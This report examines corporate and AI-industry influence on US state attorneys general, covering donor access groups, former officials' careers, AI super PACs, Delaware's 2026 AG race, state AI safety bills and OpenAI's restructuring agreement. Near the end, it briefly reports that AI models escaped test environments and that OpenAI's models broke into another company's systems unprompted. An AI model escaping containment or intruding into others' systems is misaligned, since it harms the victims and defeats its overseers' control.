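He may have been right about the merits, but the company's lawyer argued its case to him in person at a party fundraiser. Neither the people who had bought the drink nor the staff lawyers who had chosen to investigate were there to respond. An honest AG can still reach the wrong decision if she hears only one side of a case.

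Dickstein Shapiro, pitching its services to the casino company Caesars for $35,000 a month, wrote that attorneys general are "less likely to demagogue companies they know and respect". Matthew Myers, who runs the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, made the same point as a criticism after watching lobbyists and attorneys general socialize at a conference in Utah. He said an official who plays golf with someone is "less likely to see them as a piranha".

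Koster's office also settled with the drug maker Pfizer, another of the firm's clients, for $750,000. That was at least $350,000 less than Missouri would have collected by joining the other states' case. Koster said a staff lawyer had missed the deadline to join, which left Missouri with less leverage. Oregon, which has a much smaller population, also negotiated alone and got $3.4 million.

Perhaps the most lasting change came a month after the Santa Monica weekend, when Koster began requiring his consumer lawyers to get approval from his top aides before investigating any publicly traded company, or any company with more than 10 employees. He later credited the idea to an executive at the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby. An elected AG has good reasons to know what staff are investigating, but the rule also moved the politically sensitive decision to the start of a case, before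 there was a file anyone could later ask about.

AGs can also pressure companies for money. The 5-Hour Energy executives gave more than $280,000 to AGs' political funds over two years, and Lipton found that they wrote the checks after the investigation had opened. Washington's AG, Bob Ferguson, whose staff were involved in the investigation, made one of the requests for money by phone. After three states sued in 2014, the company compared such requests to a demand for "ransom". Payments made for fear of worse treatment make an AG's decisions just as suspect as payments made to buy leniency.

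RAGA sells access in tiers. In 2014, membership in its top club cost $125,000 a year and brought invitations to a private beach compound in California, where AGs had breakfast with representatives of Pfizer, Comcast and Altria. According to a membership document obtained by the watchdog group Documented (2018), donors at the $50,000 and $125,000 levels could lead private issue briefings for Republican AGs. By 2019, fees ranged from $15,000 to $250,000, according to the Center for Media and Democracy. DAGA's events also have corporate sponsors, including 5-Hour Energy at a 2014 conference.

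The bipartisan Attorney General Alliance works in much the same way. Its top donors paid $50,000 in 2020, and company executives could attend its meetings with AGs only if their company was a donor, according to Axios' *State AGs' corporate cash cow* (2022). ABC News' *About half of US state AGs went on France trip* reported that the 2024 trip was cosponsored by a mostly company-funded group. The Alliance took AGs to Rome the next year. Alaska's AG flew business class and stayed at the Waldorf Astoria, according to Cole's *Alaska AG joined another foreign junket paid for by corporate interests*. Some AGs are in litigation with companies that donate to the Alliance.

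These practices continued after Lipton's articles. Orrick's *State Attorneys General Events*, a law firm's guide for clients, lists a RAGA ski retreat in Montana in February 2026 and a DAGA conference in San Francisco two weeks later. *State Attorneys General Association Meetings*, from the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, advertises the meetings as a place to talk to AGs about "specific client concerns".

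It is hard to tell how often access changes a decision. Lipton searched for suspicious cases and found some, but that doesn't show how common they are. Tierney, the former Maine AG, called what the articles described "shocking", but estimated in 2016 that it made up at most 5 percent of what AGs do. Even 5 percent could matter a lot if it includes work involving the largest companies, since they are the ones that can afford the membership fees.

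### From attorney general to defense lawyer

At least 56 American law firms now have a "state AG practice", a group of lawyers who represent companies that AGs are investigating or might investigate. Many of these lawyers are former AGs or their former deputies. Of the 20 practices with a known starting date, nearly all began in 2015 or later.

Of 194 AGs who served at least two years between 1991 and 2020, 25 later worked at a firm with such a practice. The share rose from 6.8 percent of those who left office before 2005 to 17.9 percent of those who left later. The share who joined any large law firm rose from 28.4 to 34.9 percent. These figures leave out deputies and staff lawyers, who know the cases better than the AG does and rarely run for office.

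One account holds that companies hire former state attorneys general (AGs) for favors, because a former AG can call a friend and have an investigation dropped. An opposing account holds that companies hire them for advice on how to obey the law. The second account is plausible because many companies have large teams watching Washington but little idea that a state AG can subpoena them.

Sixteen current and former AGs, deputies and staff lawyers gave interviews on this question in 2018 and 2019, and most of what they described fits the second account. They said companies' usual lawyers tended to treat AGs as a nuisance, contest every request and run up the bill. A staff lawyer in a small state recalled spending six to nine months talking past a financial company's lawyers, until the company hired two people from AG practices and the case began to progress. Most of the sixteen thought it unusual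 for a former AG to ask directly for an investigation to be dropped, though they knew it sometimes happened.

That is useful evidence, but nine of the sixteen had worked in private practice, so they were in effect saying whether their own profession was corrupt. Also, no one compared the settlements of companies that hired a former AG with those of companies that didn't.

The same interviews also show that expertise can hurt the public even when no one in the office does the company a favor. A former AG knows how few lawyers an office has and how long it can keep a case going. Two of the staff lawyers described former colleagues using that knowledge to time a push for settlement or to bargain harder. The company may then obey the law better in future but pay less for having broken it. That would be weak capture at most, and consumers might even be better off overall.

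The prospect of such a job could also affect an AG who is still in office. She might go easy on a future client, or she might sue aggressively to show how much her services would be worth. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Some credit-rating analysts inflated the ratings of companies they expected to join, but nursing home inspectors who hoped for industry jobs were no gentler than their colleagues.

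Attorneys general who started more multistate lawsuits were more likely to join a large firm, but this difference disappeared after adjusting for the number of lawyers per resident in their state. The two measures are so closely correlated that it is impossible to tell from the career records which one matters.

A failed run for governor or senator more clearly predicted that an AG would end up at a large law firm. Since most AGs who run for governor lose, an ambitious AG has reason to consider both voters and law firms. A famous lawsuit impresses voters and may also impress a firm, as long as she hasn't made herself unacceptable to the firm's corporate clients.

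Lipton found in 2014 that at least 31 states barred elected officials from lobbying their former colleagues for a period after leaving office, but these bans often didn't cover lobbying an AG. Georgia's one-year ban applied only to lobbying the legislature and the governor. Thurbert Baker, who left office as the state's AG in January 2011, wrote repeatedly to his successor's office that year on behalf of AT&T. A spokesman for the successor said Baker was acting as a lawyer, not a lobbyist.

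### Bought leniency and shared beliefs

An AG who is lenient with her donors may be so because she agrees with them. In 2011, Oklahoma's AG, Scott Pruitt, sent federal regulators a letter accusing them of overestimating the air pollution from new gas wells. Lawyers for Devon Energy, one of the state's largest oil and gas companies, had written it, and Pruitt's staff had copied it onto state stationery with a few words changed. But Pruitt had campaigned against federal regulation in 2010, in a state that depends heavily on energy. He would probably have fought the regulators without the industry's money, though perhaps not by sending a letter that Devon wrote.

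People usually cite timing as evidence that donations influence officials' decisions. In September 2013, Florida's attorney general, Pam Bondi, said her office was considering joining New York's lawsuit against Trump University. Four days later her political committee received $25,000 from Donald Trump's foundation, and about a month after that her office decided not to act, as Wiedemann recounts. Nobody established a deal. Steel's findings show why such a sequence proves less than it seems to. If companies spend more on politics when they are in trouble, gifts will often arrive shortly before a decision, whether or not they change it.

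A better test compares a donor with a rival that did the same thing but gave nothing. An attorney general who thinks the industry is overregulated should spare both, so if she spares only the donor, that belief can't explain the difference. The test requires two companies with very similar conduct, which are hard to find in AI because there are few developers and their products differ.

Companies that give to both parties offer another test, because their donations probably don't express a belief. If a Democratic AG in one state and a Republican in another both go easy on such a company, money or access becomes the more likely reason. Wiedemann found no sign that connections to Republicans were worth more than connections to Democrats, and took this as evidence against the ideological explanation. This evidence is weak because the sample is too small to detect anything but a very large difference.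 The study also excluded companies that gave to both candidates in a race, the donors least likely to have been acting on principle.

Showing that an AG overruled her staff doesn't prove that anyone paid for the decision, because she could have favored a political ally without being paid. Steel's *Partisan bias in securities enforcement* found such favoritism at the SEC. Career staff opened investigations with little sign of partisan bias, but once a case needed approval from political appointees, a typical increase in a company's partisan alignment with the agency cut the chance of enforcement by about a fifth.

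All of these tests need records that AGs rarely publish, such as when an investigation opened, who asked to close it and why. The results would affect what a legislature should do, because a ban on donations from companies under investigation might stop an AG from granting leniency in exchange for money, but it would have no effect on one who is lenient because she believes in it.

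## AI companies' spending on state politics

AI developers came late to state politics, but their spending has grown fast. OpenAI first lobbied California officials in 2024, spending nearly $140,000, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Jenkins (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that more than $20 million of AI money had gone into state-level races by August 2026, mostly from Meta and Google. That figure comes from a count by the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the big technology companies.

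Most of AI companies' spending on state politics supports candidates the industry considers friendly. In Delaware's attorney general race, however, the money came from a group that wants more AI regulation.

### The Delaware race

Delaware's attorney general is unusually important for AI because so many companies incorporate in the state. Kathleen Jennings, the Democratic incumbent, approved OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 and was seeking a third term. Her main challenger in the September 2026 primary was Dwayne Bensing, legal director of the ACLU of Delaware, who argued that her office was too soft on corporations. By early August only Democrats had filed for the office, according to News From The States, so the primary looked likely to decide the race.

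That month a new group called the Statehouse Fund launched a $500,000 advertising campaign for Jennings. Baker (2026), in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG*, found that the fund had received $525,000 from Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, reported giving Public First Action $40 million from February onward.

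The ads apparently didn't mention AI. One presented Jennings's lawsuits against the Trump administration as a sporting contest, complete with a ringside bell.

| Source of money | Candidate | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Statehouse Fund | Jennings | $500,000 |
| Jennings's campaign | Jennings | about $475,000 |
| Justice For All PAC | Jennings | about $150,000 |
| Bensing's campaign | Bensing | about $125,000 |
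| Patty Rickman's campaign | Rickman | about $10,600 |

The campaign figures are each candidate's spending since January plus their remaining cash in August. The Statehouse Fund alone spent more than Jennings's campaign had available, and four times as much as Bensing's had.

Bensing told supporters that the ads showed Jennings "cozying up" to companies she should be regulating. Jennings's campaign manager, Carter Gramiak, called this "cornball rhetoric" and described the Statehouse Fund as "a pro-regulation group". He said the group probably supported Jennings because she had spoken publicly about the need for guardrails on AI.

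An Anthropic spokeswoman said that Public First Action had to spend the company's money on education and policy advocacy, and couldn't use it to influence any candidate's election. Bensing replied that Anthropic could have given to a 501(c)(3) charity, which doesn't take part in elections. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that can take part in elections without naming its donors. Anthropic may have chosen a 501(c)(4) because federal law limits how much a charity can lobby.

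A nonprofit could follow Anthropic's restriction exactly and still have more money for elections. Suppose a nonprofit raises $40 million from other donors and plans to spend half on public education and half on campaigns. A company then gives it another $40 million for education only. The nonprofit can now use the company's gift for all its education work and move the $20 million it had set aside for education into campaigns. This doubles its election budget to $40 million, even though none of the company's money is spent on campaigns.

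It is unclear whether this happened at Public First Action. The group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so it could have paid the Statehouse Fund with other money. Most of its other donors are secret, and Delaware's voters could learn of the Anthropic connection only because Anthropic chose to disclose its gifts.

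Jennings also had help from the Justice For All PAC, which began with $246,000 from Michael Houghton, a Wilmington lawyer who had done legal work for OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Houghton said that he had no part in OpenAI's talks with Jennings, that OpenAI had given nothing to the PAC, and that he and Jennings had been friends for years. His explanation is plausible, but like Anthropic's, it depends on trust.

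Jennings easily won the primary on September 15 (Bouthier, 2026, *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General*). In November she beat Dave Graham, a Republican who had entered the race in late August, by 63.6 percent to 36.4 percent. She was a two-term incumbent with the governor's support, so she would probably have won without the ads. That reduces any obligation to those who paid for them, but she couldn't have been sure of winning when the ads appeared.

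Gramiak's description of the Statehouse Fund as pro-regulation also omits that the fund spent half a million dollars helping to defeat Bensing, who took the stricter position on OpenAI's restructuring. This was the AI issue on which the candidates differed most clearly, and Bensing said the new structure was less safe than the old one. The fund may simply have backed the likely winner.

### California and the party groups

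In California, AI donors gave much smaller sums directly to the attorney general, Rob Bonta, who enforces the state's law on frontier developers. Bonta had raised $2.74 million by late July, according to CalMatters' *Direct Contributions*. A committee sponsored by Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, gave $19,600, and Jan Leike gave the same amount. He is apparently the researcher listed as an Anthropic employee on *Public First*, a page of Citation Needed's tracker of technology companies' political money. Anthropic's chief product officer contributed $803 in catering for a fundraiser, according to Transparency USA's *Contribution Details*.

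The two larger gifts made up 1.4 percent of Bonta's total, and 25 other donors, including PepsiCo, also gave exactly $19,600. Outside groups had spent only about $23,000 supporting Bonta, who won re-election with 65.5 percent of the vote. AI-related direct donations are therefore unlikely to have compromised Bonta in 2026.

The larger corporate gifts went to the Republican Attorneys General Association (RAGA) and the Democratic Attorneys General Association (DAGA), the two parties' fundraising groups for state attorneys general. Moore found that technology companies that develop AI gave the two groups more than $2 million between January 2025 and June 2026, more than half of it in the last few months of that period.

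| Company | To DAGA | To RAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $300,000 | at least $250,000 |
| Amazon | $280,000 | at least $125,000 |
| Meta | $205,000 | at least $200,000 |
| OpenAI | $200,000 | $75,000 |
| Anthropic | none | $250,000 |
| xAI | $25,000 | none |

These are small sums for groups that together raised about $57 million in 2025. But OpenAI made its first gift to DAGA in April 2025, when it needed two Democratic attorneys general, Jennings and Bonta, to approve its restructuring. It gave RAGA the same amount a month later, which makes it less likely that the first gift was aimed at those two officials.

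Elon Musk's company xAI gave to the Democratic Attorneys General Association (DAGA) in May 2026 while suing California Attorney General Rob Bonta over a state law on training data. Bonta was also investigating xAI over sexual deepfakes made with its Grok model. Two days after xAI's gift, Anthropic gave the Republican Attorneys General Association (RAGA) $250,000. This was Anthropic's first donation to either group and more than OpenAI gave RAGA over the whole period. Moore lists no Republican attorney general with a case against Anthropic at the time. But a company can want goodwill before it faces a case, and this applies to Anthropic as much as to Google or OpenAI.

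In February 2026 OpenAI told its staff that it wouldn't give to political action committees or 501(c)(4) nonprofits because it wanted to keep control of its political spending, according to Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*. The next month it gave $125,000 to the Democratic Attorneys General Association (DAGA). This didn't break the policy, because DAGA is legally a different kind of group, but donors to DAGA also give up control of their money.

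### Two networks with opposite aims

Two networks of super PACs compete to shape AI policy. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The following table compares the two networks, mostly as Jenkins described them in August 2026. The primary election results come from an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
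|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Anthropic |
| Size | $140 million | More than $80 million |
| Aim | One national framework in place of state-by-state rules | Stronger AI rules, and no federal freeze on state action without adequate safeguards |
| Known state spending | $5 million pledged in Florida's race for governor and $800,000 spent in Kansas's | $525,000 to the Statehouse Fund, and ads in Florida's race for governor |
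| Primaries by July | 25 of its 28 candidates had won, one had lost and two were waiting | Its candidates had won 10 of 11 races |

Both networks often back favorites, which makes their win rates less impressive. In Florida, both backed Byron Donalds, the Republican frontrunner for governor. Leading the Future also endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures.

Both networks spent most heavily on a congressional race, and they did so because of a state law. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill called the RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and three other AI-focused PACs spent nearly $19 million supporting him. He finished a close second. Because the PACs supporting him spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future, it is hard to attribute his loss to Leading the Future's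 spending.

The attack may have influenced other legislators anyway. A legislator considering a similar bill now knows that it could bring an $8 million campaign against her, and she may drop the idea before anyone spends money in her district. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, told NOTUS that the network exists partly to remove this fear, which he compared to the Death Star turning up on a politician's doorstep. Public First also planned to send candidates for attorney general a questionnaire about AI, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026).

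Anthropic itself gave to Public First Action, while the money Leading the Future received from OpenAI's side came from Brockman and his wife, who gave $25 million. Even so, people often describe the contest as OpenAI against Anthropic. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) lists both companies, along with several executives and investors, among donors who together gave more than $180 million. Listing OpenAI as a donor appears to conflict with the company's statement to its staff, unless OpenAI later changed its policy or the total counts Brockman's money as the company's.

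If Brockman's gifts count as OpenAI's, gifts from Anthropic's staff should count as Anthropic's. Citation Needed lists about $3.2 million in staff gifts to Public First's super PACs, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. But employees don't always agree with their bosses. A few at OpenAI gave $245,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future.

Meta may matter more in state races than either network. Its super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million on state-level candidates, including in California, Illinois and Texas. It also joined Google in funding a $10 million super PAC for California's legislative races. More money is likely to come from Build American AI, a nonprofit campaigning for data centers. In August 2026 the group had about $50 million and was starting a super PAC for state and federal races, according to Axios' *AI advocacy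 group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). It planned to expand its campaign as legislatures wrote their bills for 2027.

### How three safety bills changed

A company that gets a bill weakened in the legislature may never need a lenient attorney general. Companies on both sides of the public debate asked for changes to three AI safety bills.

California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them. In July 2024, Anthropic wrote to the legislature offering to support the bill if it was amended. Among other changes, it asked for much narrower enforcement before any harm had occurred. In August, legislators limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties for poor safety practices that hadn't yet caused harm or an imminent threat. They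 also dropped a proposed new agency for frontier models. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

OpenAI opposed even the amended bill, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. Google and Meta also opposed it. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, his stated reason was that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". That reads like a complaint that the bill covered too little, but the veto left the attorney general without such a law.

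Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which relies more on requiring developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it only after legislators had softened it to overcome industry resistance, according to KQED. In one important change, they dropped a requirement for outside audits, which technology companies had fought in earlier bills. Anthropic endorsed the version without audits. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they followed certain federal or European arrangements. Wiener still considers the law strong and says he worked hard to write a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign.

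New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. In November, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the condition that legislators amend it. The legislators cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Moore calls the law "severely weakened".

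The link between company requests and these changes is fairly direct for SB 1047, because Anthropic made its request in writing and legislators then did much of what it asked. The link is less clear in New York, where several companies and investors wanted a weaker bill and Hochul had her own reasons to want one, so nobody can attribute the smaller fines to a single request.

The requests may have been made in good faith. A developer might think that an attorney general with no technical staff would misuse a power to punish it before any harm occurred. But SB 1047 was mainly about disasters that a model could help cause. The best time to penalize poor safety practices is before such a disaster, and the change to the bill would have made it harder for the attorney general to act that early.

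Lobbying spending is a poor guide to which companies got the policies they wanted. In California in 2025, OpenAI spent about $155,000 on lobbying and Anthropic more than $200,000, according to Piedmont Exedra. Google spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying that covered generative AI and state technology budgets. In 2024, it had spent $10 million to defeat AI regulations and an unrelated bill to fund journalism. Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 probably cost little by comparison, and it may have had more effect than most of the paid lobbying.

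### The task force with OpenAI and Microsoft

Companies can also work with attorneys general (AGs) on the standards AGs will expect of them. On November 13, 2025, AGs Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, announced an AI task force in partnership with developers including OpenAI and Microsoft. The task force would identify new problems, develop "basic safeguards" for developers, and give AGs a permanent forum to coordinate their responses, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025).

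The Attorney General Alliance, a bipartisan group whose corporate donors pay for the chance to meet attorneys general (AGs), hosts the task force. The companies seem to do more than attend. Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, describes two AGs as leading the task force "in conjunction with" people from Microsoft and OpenAI.

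There is a good case for including them. Most attorneys general have nobody on staff who has trained a large model, and engineers who have know which safeguards work and what they cost. Without their help, attorneys general might demand useless safeguards. Three months earlier, Jackson had helped lead a letter warning AI companies about chatbots and children. Jackson now said that Congress hadn't put basic protections in place and that attorneys general couldn't wait.

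The companies could steer the safeguards toward what they already do. Suppose the task force recommends that developers test how chatbots handle conversations about self-harm, as OpenAI already does, but does not call for independent checks of those tests. If an AG later sued OpenAI over poor tests, the company could argue that it had followed the AGs' own recommendations. The AG could still win, but less easily.

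The partnership didn't stop AGs from criticizing the partners. Less than four weeks after the launch, the AGs sent their December letter about harmful chatbot answers to companies including OpenAI and Microsoft. But a letter puts little burden on a company. A better measure of the task force's independence is whether its safeguards require anything that OpenAI and Microsoft weren't already doing, and whether outside safety researchers and injured users have as much say in them as the companies do.

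### Money from a company that wants regulation

Jennings's campaign answered Bensing by pointing out that her supporters favored regulation. This is only a partial answer, because a company can support a rule that hurts its competitors and still hope to escape enforcement itself. According to Citation Needed, critics make a similar charge against Anthropic, saying that the policies it promotes would benefit its business.

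Anthropic's position in Delaware is especially delicate because it is incorporated there and Jennings, the state's attorney general, oversees its main rival, OpenAI. She told the Washington Blade (2026) that "we are in the boardroom" at OpenAI, through independent directors who report to her office several times a year. An attorney general who felt grateful to Anthropic could be too gentle with it or too harsh with OpenAI.

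There is no evidence that Jennings has done either. She approved OpenAI's restructuring about ten months before the Statehouse Fund's ads, so the ads can't explain that decision. If Public First Action backed Jennings because she already wanted guardrails on AI, its money may not have changed her views.

Supporters of Public First could also argue that its money is a counterweight. Without Anthropic and its allies, most of the AI money in state politics would come from companies and investors who want lighter rules. This argument is reasonable for legislators, who vote on rules for the whole industry. A legislator who fears Leading the Future may be braver if Public First will defend her.

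The argument is much weaker for an attorney general, who makes decisions about individual companies. When she is deciding whether to investigate Anthropic, money linked to Anthropic gives her a second company to worry about offending rather than cancelling the influence of money linked to OpenAI.

The fairest test would be how an attorney general treats OpenAI and Anthropic after similar conduct. Both have disclosed that their models escaped from test environments, but in the known incidents, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to, while a researcher had challenged Anthropic's model to get out. An attorney general who investigated only OpenAI could defend that choice on the facts. Her critics could still point to the Statehouse Fund, and she couldn't easily prove them wrong because most of Public First Action's other donors are secret.

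## The bargain over OpenAI's restructuring

Long before anyone paid for advertisements in Delaware's election, OpenAI wanted to change its corporate structure. The attorneys general (AGs) of Delaware and California, Kathleen Jennings and Rob Bonta, could each have sued to stop it. Instead, in October 2025 both promised not to object, in return for commitments on safety and control that they would have been very unlikely to win in an ordinary consumer case. Nine months later, OpenAI's models hacked another company, which was an early test of how effective the commitments were.

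### Why two attorneys general had a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it launched a commercial subsidiary to raise money from investors, and the nonprofit managed that business.

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. For OpenAI, that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorney general therefore legally represented everyone on earth while answering to the voters of a state of about a million people.

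Bonta had authority over OpenAI because it operates in California. The state's charity supervision statute makes the attorney general responsible for protecting charitable assets, and it covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. The California Department of Justice (2025) relied on this statute in its memorandum of understanding with OpenAI.

Both attorneys general gave OpenAI a promise not to object rather than a license. Their leverage in the talks was that each could choose to sue over the misuse of charitable assets. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival, had drawn Bonta into a federal lawsuit against the company. In early 2025 Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from that case, as MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reported, and he kept the decision about whether to sue OpenAI for himself.

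### From the first plan to the deal

Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news of the planned change. OpenAI published its plan that December. The business would be run by a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would own shares but no longer control the business. It would hire its own staff and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

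Under the plan, the attorneys general would also have lost nearly all their oversight of OpenAI's business, because they supervise charities and the nonprofit would no longer have controlled the business. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points this out. It was published by Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose organizers include Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018.

Opposition grew over the winter. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen argued that investors taking control of OpenAI should pay the nonprofit a premium of at least $30 billion for that control, according to The Markup (2025). In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, and Not For Private Gain sent both attorneys general an open letter.

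On May 5, OpenAI retreated, saying the nonprofit would keep control of the new company. Jennings's office attributes the change to prompting from her and Bonta. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California civic groups, gives much of the credit to its own campaign. Both accounts could be right, since the groups' complaints threatened OpenAI mainly because an attorney general could act on them. Ten days later, OpenAI still disputed the April petition, telling Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions".

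The AGs also used the review to raise chatbot safety, which has little to do with who appoints a company's directors. On September 5, a few days after meeting OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, they wrote that they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers, according to AP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). Less than three weeks later, Bonta said he was "encouraged" after speaking with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI had an unusually good reason to respond because it was waiting for a decision from both officials.

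OpenAI formally notified California of the transaction on October 10 and 13. The agreement with Bonta is dated October 27, and Jennings issued her statement of no objection the next day.

### What OpenAI promised, and what a court could enforce

The deal left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 percent of the new company and special "Class N" shares that give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The table below lists the main commitments, mostly as they appear in California's agreement. The last column is this report's judgment based on the wording, not a court's ruling.

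| Subject | Commitment | Could a court enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and must approve any change to its mission | Yes, while the nonprofit keeps its Class N shares, which its board may choose to give up |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits | Partly. The rule is in the company's charter, but someone would have to prove why the directors acted |
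| Safety and Security Committee | It stays at the nonprofit and can require safeguards, including halting a release. Its chair can't be a director of the company | The rule about the chair, easily. A failure to use the power, with difficulty |
| Notice to the AG | 21 days' written notice before a change of control, a change to the mission, a cut in the nonprofit's rights, or a headquarters move out of California | Yes |
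| Access | Senior company staff meet the AG's office quarterly, nonprofit directors meet it twice a year, and the company publishes an annual report | Whether the meetings happen, yes. Whether anyone is frank in them, hardly |
| California presence | The nonprofit and the company both keep their headquarters in the state | Weakly, because the promise gives way to the boards' legal duties and the mission |
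| Young users | OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others | Barely, since almost any measure would satisfy it |

Disputes over California's agreement with OpenAI go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Bonta's elected successor as attorney general will inherit it, and OpenAI can't withdraw on its own even if that successor is friendlier. But a friendlier attorney general could agree to end the agreement or never enforce it.

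The agreement sets no fine for breaking a promise. If OpenAI failed to send a notice, a judge would probably order it to send one. The promise to expand hiring in California is even weaker, because it appears only in the preamble, where parties normally describe the background to a contract.

The safety committee's powers are also hard for outsiders to assess. The agreement defines them partly by reference to a September 2024 board document that, according to Not For Private Gain, isn't public. OpenAI must give Bonta the contract that sets out the committee's right to approve safety decisions, but the public can't check whether he is enforcing its terms.

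In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. But the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain concludes that it therefore isn't legally binding.

### What each side stood to lose

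If the talks had failed, OpenAI could have kept its old structure or gone ahead and fought two states in court. Either choice would have held up a great deal of business. Under new terms that accompanied the deal, Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI was also moving toward a stock market listing, and few investors would want to buy shares in a company while two states were disputing who controlled it. The dollar cost of delay is hard to estimate, but OpenAI clearly had much more to lose from another year of review than the AGs did.

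The main risk for the attorneys general was losing in court. A judge might have ruled that the nonprofit's board was entitled to approve the transaction, leaving Jennings and Bonta unable to block it or impose conditions. They would also have had to fight a very rich company for years while their offices handled plenty of other work.

The attorneys general also had political reasons to settle. On September 4, 2025, the day before the AGs' letter about children, Governor Matt Meyer announced that Delaware would be the first state to join a certification program run by OpenAI (Delaware Office of the Governor, *Delaware First State in the Nation to Partner with OpenAI*, 2025). On the day of the deal, he said he was "proud" that OpenAI would keep calling Delaware home (Delaware Office of the Governor, *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI*,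 2025). US Senator Chris Coons was "thrilled" and said the agreement reinforced Delaware's position in corporate governance (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Both men would probably have been less pleased with a lawsuit, and Jennings was about to seek a third term.

According to the preamble to the California agreement, OpenAI brings the state thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefit. When Bonta announced the concessions he had secured, he listed the company's commitment to stay in California alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

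A promise to stay in California is an odd thing for a charity regulator to ask for. A head office in San Francisco does little for humanity as a whole, though it does a lot for California and for an attorney general who has to run for office there. A more generous reading is that keeping OpenAI's assets in the state keeps them clearly within reach of California's charity law. Either way, the promise is only worth bargaining for if the company might leave, and OpenAI didn't give up much by making it, because it includes an exception for the boards' legal duties.

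### The critics and the attorneys general's reply

Weissman objected that the nonprofit's control over the company is "illusory", because there is no evidence that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The overlap between the two boards supports this. When the deal closed, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI had a year to find a second who did not. The people who can fire the company's directors are therefore mostly those directors themselves. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Experts and advocates raised similar worries in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, and some thought OpenAI might be misusing charitable tax exemptions.

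Critics also doubted that the nonprofit got a fair price. Its 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion at closing. Under the old structure it reportedly held only about 2 percent of the equity, but it was also entitled to all profits above the caps on investors' returns. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of those caps, so nobody outside the negotiations can say whether the exchange was fair.

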